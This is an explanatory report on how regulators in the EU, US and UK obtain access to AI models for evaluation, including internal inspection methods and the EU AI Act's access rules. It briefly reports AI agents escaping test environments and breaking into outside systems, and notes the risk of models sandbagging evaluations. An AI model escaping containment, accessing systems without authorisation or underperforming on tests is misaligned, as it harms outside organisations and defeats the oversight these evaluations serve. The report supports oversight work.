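# Giving a regulator inference access to an AI model and the means to inspect it internally

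## What a regulator's evaluation environment is

An evaluation environment is the setting in which someone other than an AI model's developer can test the model. It consists of a connection to the model, the computers and software on either side of that connection, and rules about who may use it and how. Regulators need such environments because developers keep the most capable commercial models on their own servers and sell only access to them. Governments have mostly had to rely on what developers write about what these models can do.

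Suppose a developer reports that its new model cannot find exploitable flaws in software well enough to help an attacker, and the regulator doubts it. The developer's testers may have prompted the model poorly, or tested a version with its safety filters switched on, which would hide the ability without removing it. More paperwork will not settle either point, so the regulator decides to question the model itself. An ordinary customer account is poorly suited to this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that filters can obscure what a model is able to do, and that usage limits can keep the number of runs too small for sound statistics. The developer may also be able to read the regulator's questions, and the regulator cannot see the computation behind the answers.

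### What happens inside the model

One question in the regulator's test contains a short program and asks which of four marked lines, A to D, has a memory error. The right answer is C, but the model replies, "I can't help with that."

A language model is a long calculation that uses a very large number of fixed values, called weights or parameters, which the developer set by training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. When a question arrives, software cuts it into tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which might become "com", "put" and "ation". Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the lists pass through the model's layers one after another, each layer combining them with its own weights. One run from input to output is called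 a forward pass, and it produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The software turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. It then uses a sampling rule to pick a token, adds that token to the text, and begins the next pass.

A log-probability is the logarithm of one of those probabilities. Suppose "I", the token that opens the refusal, has a probability of 0.97, "C" has 0.02, and "A", "B" and "D" have 0.002 each. The natural logarithms are about −0.03, −3.9 and −6.2. A regulator who sees only the text gets a refusal, while one who also sees the log-probabilities learns that C is ten times as likely as any other letter. This hints that the model found the error and that its refusal hides this. A single question can give only a hint, but over several hundred questions the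 regulator could count how often the right letter is the most likely of the four.

Activations are the numbers that the model's layers pass along. Unlike the weights, they change with every input. Interpretability tools relate activations or weights to something a person can name. A probe is a small classifier that works on activations. The regulator runs many sound and faulty programs through the model, records the activations at one layer, and checks whether a probe can learn to tell the two groups apart. If it can, the model contains information about the error, whatever it replied, though it may not use that information. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations up into a large set of features that people find easier to interpret, only a few of which are active at a time. In steering, the evaluator adds or removes a direction in the activations during the forward pass, perhaps one associated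 with refusing, and sees whether the model now answers C. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes more than a dozen other techniques and sorts them by the access each one needs.

A gradient measures how much a chosen result would change if some other number changed slightly. The regulator can take the log-probability of C as the result and compute its derivative with respect to the input, the activations or the weights. Derivatives with respect to the input show which parts of the program the answer depends on and help the regulator search for wordings that make C more likely. Training repeatedly computes the gradient with respect to the weights and moves every weight a small step in the direction that improves the result. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. The regulator might fine-tune the model on answered questions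 of the same type and then ask about the faulty program again. Fine-tuning can make a large difference. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures.

### Kinds and levels of access

The usual names for degrees of access come from software testing. With black-box access, the regulator sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals or controls, such as log-probabilities or selected activations. White-box access gives the regulator full use of the weights, activations and gradients, including the ability to alter the model. Casper and colleagues describe a variant called de facto white-box access, in which an evaluator can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy the weights. They use "outside-the-box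 access" to mean access to information about the model, such as its training data, source code and internal test results.

Authors define these categories differently. Casper and colleagues hold that fine-tuning requires at least de facto white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also count access to the raw chain of thought, the model's full intermediate reasoning, as black-box. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the British defence think tank RUSI, places it one level higher. A regulator that asks for "grey-box access" may therefore not get what it had in mind, and would do better to list the operations it wants. Bucknall and Trager's taxonomy is useful for this because it classifies access by whether the evaluator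 can sample from the model, fine-tune it, inspect its internals, modify them, or obtain information about the model.

Charnock and colleagues also consider two things the colours leave out: how much the developer tells the evaluator and how long the evaluator has. From these they propose three access levels, which have no official standing. Each level includes what the one below it offers.

| Level | Use of the model | Information about the model | Time |
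|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, versions from different points in training, a version without refusals, chain of thought, safety filters on or off | System prompt, topics included in and excluded from training data, details of safety measures, summary statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Adds settings used when the model runs, description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
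| AL3 | Adds full access to activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines, direct access to the filters | Adds detailed breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

Extra resources in one column do not make up for a shortage in another. Even with the full training data, an evaluator may not find a hidden trigger that white-box access would expose, and activations are of limited use to a team with little time to analyze them.

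Charnock and colleagues match their levels to three standards in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" methods. They concede that others may read the Code differently, and that they could judge company practice only from what companies had published. Companies gave outside evaluators less time than even AL1 calls for. Those testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had about a week. Practice was even further from AL3, since as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had piloted white-box access on a closed model. They were also writing about external evaluations in general, and Hurel and colleagues, who adopted the levels, explicitly excluded government regulators from their study. A regulator can therefore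 use the same terms without treating AL3 as the most access it could have.

### The parts of the environment

The endpoint is the address to which the regulator's software sends questions and from which it receives answers. It must keep giving access to a known version of the model, because nobody can check a result against a version that is no longer available. A regulator will often want access to other versions besides the one on sale, such as a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. That model would probably attempt the question about the faulty program straight away.

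The endpoint needs enough computing capacity to run thousands of questions, many of them repeated. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission set minimum requirements for performance, latency and throughput when it requests access. Storing activations and fine-tuning require further capacity. To test whether the model can attack a computer system, and not merely answer questions about one, the regulator also needs practice machines and scaffolding, the software that lets a model call tools and work through many steps. The same model can score considerably differently with different scaffolding, so a regulator with poor scaffolding may clear a model that it should not have.

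Analysis tools are the programs that run the tests, score the answers and, where access allows, read or change activations and compute gradients. The developer's own code is valuable because, as Casper and colleagues observe, getting fine-tuning to work can take weeks or months of trial and error, which an outside team would otherwise have to repeat.

A network boundary around the environment keeps the weights and the developer's other secrets from leaving, and it keeps the model under test from reaching outside systems. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German outlet Heise, the European Commission sent formal information requests to several AI companies after models broke out of their test environments.

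Logs record who connected, what they ran and what came back. The regulator needs them to repeat a test and defend its finding, and the developer wants them so it can spot leaks. But a developer that holds the logs may also hold the regulator's questions, and could prepare its next model for them. For that reason, the Commission may require a provider to switch off logging that would track the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

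The environment also includes people and rules. The regulator needs staff who can write tests and interpret results, and the developer needs someone to keep the endpoint running; Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison. The rules cover who gets an account and when it expires, what evaluators may take away, and what happens when the two sides disagree. For disagreements, Casper and colleagues want a procedure that lets a developer object to a specific request and have someone else decide.

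### Who does the testing

How the environment works depends on who has the right to use it. A regulator with legal powers can demand access and penalise a refusal. The main example is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office's enforcement powers over these providers began to apply on 2 August 2026, and it can run its own evaluation if a provider's answer is unsatisfactory.

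A government institute that relies on voluntary testing has public funding and often security-cleared experts, but it can test a model only if the developer agrees. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is one example, and Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers and has focused on national security since 2025.

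Private evaluators have only the access that their agreement with the developer gives them. METR, a non-profit that measures how much substantial work AI systems can do on their own, is one of the best known. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, lists pilots with METR and pre-release tests by AISI and CAISI as examples of deeper access. But it concludes that outside access generally still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to black-box access.

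A public body's legal powers do not always match its access to models. In May 2026, before the AI Office had enforcement powers, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but Anthropic had made no such offer for its Mythos model after four or five meetings. AISI, which had no power to compel access, had already tested Mythos, The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. etailment reported that by September the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with both companies about them.

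### Evidence against exposure

Deeper access gives better evidence but exposes more secrets. Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that it does not. In the example, if the model produces working exploits, the regulator can conclude that the developer's claim is false without examining any activations. If the model fails a thousand times, the regulator still cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or the questions were badly put. Log-probabilities, fine-tuning and probes are then worth using despite the added exposure. They cannot prove that the ability is absent either, since Casper and colleagues call the methods for reading a model's knowledge imperfect, but they reduce the doubt.

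Withholding the weights file is not enough to protect a model. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator may be able to work out details of a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities alone, and that activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model itself.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because it carries less risk than deeper access, the same method works on any model, and the results match how the system behaves in use. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs deeper access. Its argument is strongest where the regulator cares about the product as sold, and weaker for the claim in the example, which concerns an ability that filters or training may be hiding.

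Structured access aims to give outsiders evidence about a model without giving them the developer's secrets. Toby Shevlane set out the idea in *Structured access* (2022), where the original concern was misuse by customers. Instead of publishing a model for anyone to download, the developer keeps it and lets others use it under restrictions that they cannot get round by modifying or reverse-engineering it. In 2023 Bucknall and Trager applied the idea to safety research. They reviewed published papers and interviewed researchers, some of whom had dropped projects because they lacked access. They found that most evaluations of the time needed little more than sampling, whereas interpretability work often required inspecting and modifying the model's internals. They proposed "research APIs", interfaces with more functions than customers get. In 2024 Casper and colleagues discussed another arrangement,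 in which auditors write their tests with full access to a mock model and then submit them to be run on the real one.

The problem was still open in mid-2024, when Anka Reuel and colleagues wrote in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that existing interfaces were too shallow and inflexible for much evaluation work. That December, in *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson named the subject "model access governance" and wrote that decision-makers poorly understood the effects of different kinds of access. In Shevlane's original scheme, the developer decides who gets which kind of access. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make part of that decision itself.

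## Demanding access by law: the European Union

The Commission's power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law that sets duties for companies offering AI in the European Union. Part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Article 53 requires providers of these models to document them and to have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause harm across the EU. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

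These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could not enforce them. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Article 92 of the Act briefly sets out the power to evaluate a model. The practical rules are in the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

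### From written questions to an evaluation

The AI Office prefers to begin by discussing open questions with the provider, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. If these do not settle its concerns, it can send a formal request for information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, the Office must state in the request its legal basis and purpose, what information it wants and by when, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. For example, the developer in the previous section reports that its model cannot find exploitable software flaws. The Office could ask for the internal test results and the prompts used in the tests, and ask whether the safety filters were on.

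Before requesting access to the model, the Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted this step to be compulsory because the provider's existing documents might make deeper access unnecessary, but the Commission kept it optional. The dialogue also lets the Office find out which versions and tools the provider has before writing its demand.

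The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds on which the AI Office may evaluate a model, in both cases after consulting the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. The first is to check whether a provider is meeting its obligations, but only if the information the Office gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after the Act's scientific panel has sent the Office a "qualified alert". This second ground covers only models with systemic risk, but the Office can use it without first finding that requested information was insufficient.

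CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, argued that access to a model should be a last resort. Article 92 supports that reading when the Office is checking compliance, but much less clearly when it is investigating systemic risk. If the developer's model in the example carries systemic risk, the Office could probably start an evaluation without first showing that the paperwork was inadequate. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission counts cyber offence among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address.

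### What the Commission can ask for

The European Commission requests access by a decision addressed to the provider. Under Article 92, the request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the period for providing access, and the fines for failing to do so. Article 2 of the Commission's Implementing Regulation also requires the decision to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and lists what access may include.

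| Item in Article 2 | What a regulator could do with it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Application programming interfaces (APIs) | Run test questions and read any signals the interface returns | Which functions the interface must have |
| Internal access | Use versions and interfaces that customers never see | The Regulation does not define the term |
| Source code | Check how the developer runs the model and filters its answers | Whether this covers research code as well as the product's |
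| Model weights | Compute activations and gradients, or fine-tune the model | Whether the Commission receives a copy |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which version is running and with which filters | What happens if another company owns the servers |
| Inspecting and modifying the system state during interaction with the model | Probably read activations and steer the model | The Regulation does not define "system state" |
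| All levels of access that employees have | Use the developer's own test tools | What employees can do differs from one developer to the next |

The list describes what access "may" include, so the Commission does not automatically get all of it. Whatever it requests must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. The Commission can also request access beyond the list, including more than an employee has, because the text says that access "may include but is not limited to" an employee's level of access.

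The decision may set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before an answer) and throughput (how much the model can process in a given time). These requirements determine which tests are practical. If the regulator wants to ask 500 questions about faulty programs 100 times each, it needs 50,000 runs. These would take about three and a half days at ten runs a minute, or 50 minutes at a thousand a minute. Without minimum requirements, a provider could formally comply by offering an endpoint too slow to use.

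A broader rule requires providers to ensure that access is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The Regulation gives no examples. Obvious candidates would be a cap on the number of queries and a contract term that forbids certain tests. A safety filter that blocks questions about software flaws would arguably count too, if the evaluation is meant to find out what the model can do. But a provider could dispute whether a constraint "materially" impedes an evaluation, or whether the evaluation is "appropriate".

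The provider must give access without undue delay and within the time limit in the decision. Before the limit expires, it can ask for more time, and the Commission then considers whether the reasons are good enough and whether an extension would harm the investigation. The Regulation includes no procedure for contesting the terms of access before complying.

### What the Regulation leaves open

Article 2 does not name activations, gradients or interpretability tools. Someone who has the weights, working code and enough computing power can calculate activations and gradients, so a decision that grants all three would in practice cover both. It is less clear whether a decision would cover them if it grants only an API and the right to inspect the "system state", which could mean the numbers inside the model during a forward pass or the condition of the software around the model. A careful decision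 would therefore name the operations the Commission needs. For example, it could require an endpoint that returns the activations at chosen layers, accepts altered ones, and computes the gradient of a chosen log-probability.

Because the decision may specify "tools", the Commission can probably ask for interpretability tools that the developer already has, such as its sparse autoencoders. It is less clear that the developer must build new ones, since Article 92 and the Regulation both refer to giving access. Similarly, the Commission has a good case for using a helpful-only model if the developer trained one for its own tests. Otherwise, the Commission may have to do the fine-tuning itself, which is another reason to want the weights.

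The Regulation also has no rule on who pays for the computing and the engineers' time, how long an evaluation lasts, or where the model runs. Access to weights could mean a copy on the Commission's servers or an account on the developer's servers.

BSA also pointed out that many providers do not own the machines that host their models and may have no right to let the Commission into another company's cloud. It asked the Commission to limit the duty to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls and to approach other hosts separately. The final text adopts neither proposal. The hosting problem matters less than BSA suggests for openly released models, since the Commission can download the weights and run them itself.

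### How the draft changed

The Commission published a draft of the Regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes the draft at length, and its list of the kinds of access the Commission could demand was already much the same. CCIA Europe, an industry association, called the access "unlimited" and wanted the Commission to use APIs where possible. BSA, another industry association, wanted the Commission to remove source code, weights and employee-level access from the list and to replace "modify" with "inspect", arguing that Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model but not intervene in it.

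BSA's main argument about weights was that regulators elsewhere expect developers to guard them closely, and that compelling access would set a precedent for governments with weaker security or less respect for the rule of law. These concerns are serious if the regulator receives a copy of the weights. BSA also claimed that the AI Office could fully achieve its aims through controlled APIs, joint testing or secure environments in which the developer keeps custody. An ordinary API would not allow the internal tests described in the previous section, but a secure environment might, if it let the evaluator compute with the weights without removing them. On secure environments, BSA's position is closer to the Commission's than its call to delete the word "weights" suggests.

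The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, supported broad access. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) cited METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR had warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance by the model. Uuk concluded that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning. Raw chain of thought could have given METR some of what it lacked without exposing any weights.

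The Commission kept every item that the industry associations had wanted to remove, but it added the sentence about appropriateness. BSA had complained that nothing in the draft tied the scope of access to the purpose of the evaluation, and AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had proposed "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". "Appropriate" is a looser standard than "necessary". The minimum technical requirements and the ban on impeding constraints also favour the regulator. The Commission probably added both after the consultation, since neither appears in PPC Land's account of the draft or in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

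Uuk had also asked for an explicit right to test models both with and without safety measures, evaluation periods that match a model's complexity and risk, and published summaries of the findings. The final text includes none of these. The Commission also kept its power to have a provider's logging disabled, despite opposition from both industry associations.

### Who carries out the evaluation

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. Article 4 of the Implementing Regulation normally requires the Commission to find these experts through a call for expressions of interest with published selection criteria. The Commission may build a standing list from the responses and later choose experts from it without a new procedure. It may also hire experts under the EU's general financial rules, or directly appoint members of the scientific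 panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts.

CCIA Europe objected to appointing evaluators from the panel. One of the panel's main tasks is to warn the AI Office about systemic risks, so a member could help raise an alert and then be paid to find out whether it was justified. The Commission kept this option, which gives the AI Office quick access to people with the right knowledge. But the concern about impartiality is reasonable, and the Regulation does not bar a member who supported an alert from working on the evaluation that follows.

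Article 3 tells the Commission what to consider when it judges an expert's independence:

- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources
- earlier appointments to conduct evaluations for the Commission
- contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation

The Commission weighs these factors, and none of them automatically excludes a candidate. Experts must declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment and keep what they learn confidential. The Commission must assess their information security before appointing them.

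Uuk thought the draft's criteria too weak and compared them with those of other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency considers its experts' employment in the industry over the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires declarations covering five years. But he accepted that few people can evaluate advanced models and that many of them work for the developers. He therefore proposed letting experts move straight from industry until August 2028, with stricter rules after that and a 12-month ban on joining a provider once an appointment ends. The final text includes the declaration of interest he wanted and lets the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt, but it does not ban later employment with a provider.

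The Regulation lets providers object to an appointed expert, an option CCIA Europe had found missing from the draft. For example, a developer that learns the expert worked for a competitor eight months ago can send the Commission "reasoned observations" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. The Commission may then end the appointment, but only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove this. Recent work for a competitor might not be enough, since it is only one factor among several. The provider has no veto, and the Regulation does not pause the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection. The clause on dismissal also seems to contain a drafting error, because it refers to observations under paragraph 4 of Article 3, but they are in paragraph 5.

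### Evaluators under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers evaluations that a provider arranges itself, using its own staff or outsiders. Signing the Code is voluntary and is one way for a provider to show that it meets its duties under the Act. PPC Land reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to it, while Meta declined. BSA interprets Measure 3.5 of the Code as allowing signatories to offer an API, testing on their premises or secure hardware instead of giving evaluators the weights.

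BSA argued that the Implementing Regulation should ask for no more than that. But the two sets of rules have different purposes. Under the Code, a provider gathers evidence about its own model and has a large say in who tests it and how. Article 92 is for cases where the Commission doubts that evidence or sees a risk the provider has not dealt with. If the provider could then limit the Commission to the access it had chosen for its own evaluators, the Commission's check might repeat a weakness in the original tests. The Commission's power also applies to companies that never signed the Code.

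The provider's own evaluations still matter to the regulator. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for the AI Act, said in November that the Act requires developers of very capable models to use outside experts. She also said that the Commission had asked the largest companies how they do so. A convincing answer could make an evaluation by the AI Office less urgent.

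### Corrective measures and fines

If the evaluation confirms a problem, Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to correct it or reduce the risk. In serious cases, the Commission can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also accept commitments from the provider and make them binding. The Implementing Regulation adds interim measures for urgent cases, which may include keeping a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the provider broke the law. CCIA Europe argued that the Act allows such measures only for AI systems, not for models, so a provider might challenge them in court.

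Refusing access is enough for the Commission to fine a provider under Article 101. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum is €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €6 million. The Commission can impose less than the maximum.

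Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes. The draft had set the minimum at 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. A request for access restarts that period, up to an overall limit of ten years. A court case can extend that limit.

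A fine does not give the regulator the access it wanted. Neither Article 92 nor the Implementing Regulation describes a way for the Commission to enter a developer's systems without the developer's cooperation. Uuk also noticed that the Act and the draft mention periodic penalty payments, which build up while a company refuses to comply, without saying when the Commission may impose them or how large they can be. The final Regulation does not say either. A rich provider determined to protect its weights might therefore pay the fine, although it would also risk losing the European market for that model.

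### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes that providers with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

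The Commission then turned to two incidents from the summer. OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman, asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

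In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the Commission as investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays Euronews' report that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found them insufficient. That finding did not yet meet the condition for a compliance evaluation, because Article 92 refers to information gathered under Article 91. The Office sent formal requests instead.

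In early November, Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission also wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, ECO reports. She said the Commission had learned of some from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. An honest reply to an Article 91 request can therefore be incomplete. Testing the model would not produce a list of past incidents either, but access to any records kept on the hosting infrastructure might help.

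Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. News coverage up to that point reports no Article 92 decision requesting access to a model, but there could be an unreported one, since the Implementing Regulation does not require the Commission to announce such decisions.

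The incidents have also exposed a dispute about whether the power covers models before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act therefore does not cover testing. Bloomberg's sources said instead that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can demand access to a model once it is on the market but may need the developer's consent to test it before then.

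## Obtaining access by agreement: the United States and the United Kingdom

Government testers in the United States and the United Kingdom need the developer's consent for any access beyond what a paying customer gets. Neither CAISI, the American testing centre, nor AISI, its British counterpart, can fine a company that refuses. Both have nevertheless tested models before release, and the European Commission may have no power to demand such early testing.

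### How a voluntary agreement works

Each agreement is between one agency and one developer. The first American agreements date from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding with CAISI's predecessor. These covered access to new models before and after public release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. A memorandum of understanding records what each side intends to do, and courts usually cannot enforce it. If a developer holds a model back, the agency can try to persuade the developer to share it, or wait for the release and test the public version with the safety filters on.

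Developers have reasons to agree. Government testers may hold security clearances and know about weapons or methods of attack that a company's own staff cannot study. The developer may learn of a flaw before its customers do, and it stays on good terms with a government that could otherwise regulate it. If a developer says its model cannot find exploitable software flaws, outsiders will find the claim easier to believe if a government agency has tested the model and agrees.

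But these reasons are weakest when a developer expects the agency to contradict its claim, which is when the test matters most. Such a developer has good reason to offer a weaker version of the model, allow less time, or decline altogether.

### CAISI's agreements and tests

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

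On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models then unreleased. The agreements also cover joint research and testing after release.

Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This avoids the kind of refusal the regulator met in the example. NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations used such models, or which developers supplied them.

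The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government can take part. CAISI could therefore test a model on a software flaw that an intelligence agency knows about and the developer does not. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback on the evaluations.

Microsoft said it would work with government scientists to build shared datasets and workflows for testing its models, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Working together saves time and helps the government learn how the model behaves in Microsoft's own systems. It is less suited to checking a claim the government doubts, because the developer would know the test questions.

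CAISI also works with other partners to write tests. It created DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes, with Scale AI, a company that produces data and evaluations for AI developers. A test like this needs only black-box access. Scale ran about 30 models on it, and the best were right about 67% of the time, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous.

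NIST's announcement describes black-box testing, sometimes with the safeguards off. It does not mention weights, activations, gradients or log-probabilities. The research part of the agreements could allow more, but NIST has given no example of CAISI inspecting a closed model's internals.

The terms can also change without any new law. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The effect on testing seems to have been modest. Tom's Hardware found that the centre still did largely the same job, evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

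### The 30-day preview

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had instead told companies to send the government the results of their own safety tests before releasing new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. By early May 2026, however, some of his officials wanted the government to have first access to new models, without the power to block their release, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

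Trump signed an order along these lines on 2 June. An earlier draft had given the government 90 days with a model, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access* reports that the final version cut this to 30. The procedure has three steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
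2. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

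The law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit. This leaves a gap at the second step, because the government needs to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous enough to qualify, but the developer decides whether to come forward. A developer that wrongly believes its model cannot find exploitable flaws would see little point in coming forward.

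Thirty days is reasonable for black-box testing. Any 30 consecutive days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, and Charnock and colleagues set 20 business days as the minimum for their lowest access level. But the order sets the period at "up to" 30 days, so a developer could offer a week. The preview also covers only cyber capabilities, while CAISI's agreements extend to biological and chemical risks.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the detailed framework for these tests. It did not publish the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It invited OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic to a meeting about the tests, and Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026) adds that the reporting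 requirements were also secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer could train its model on the questions and an attacker could learn from them. The case for keeping the terms of access secret is weaker, because publishing whether the government gets log-probabilities, or a version of the model without safeguards, would not reveal any test questions. Until the White House publishes these terms, outsiders cannot judge whether a model that passed was tested seriously.

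### CAISI's position in late 2026

CAISI has few resources for the amount of testing the government now expects. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director.

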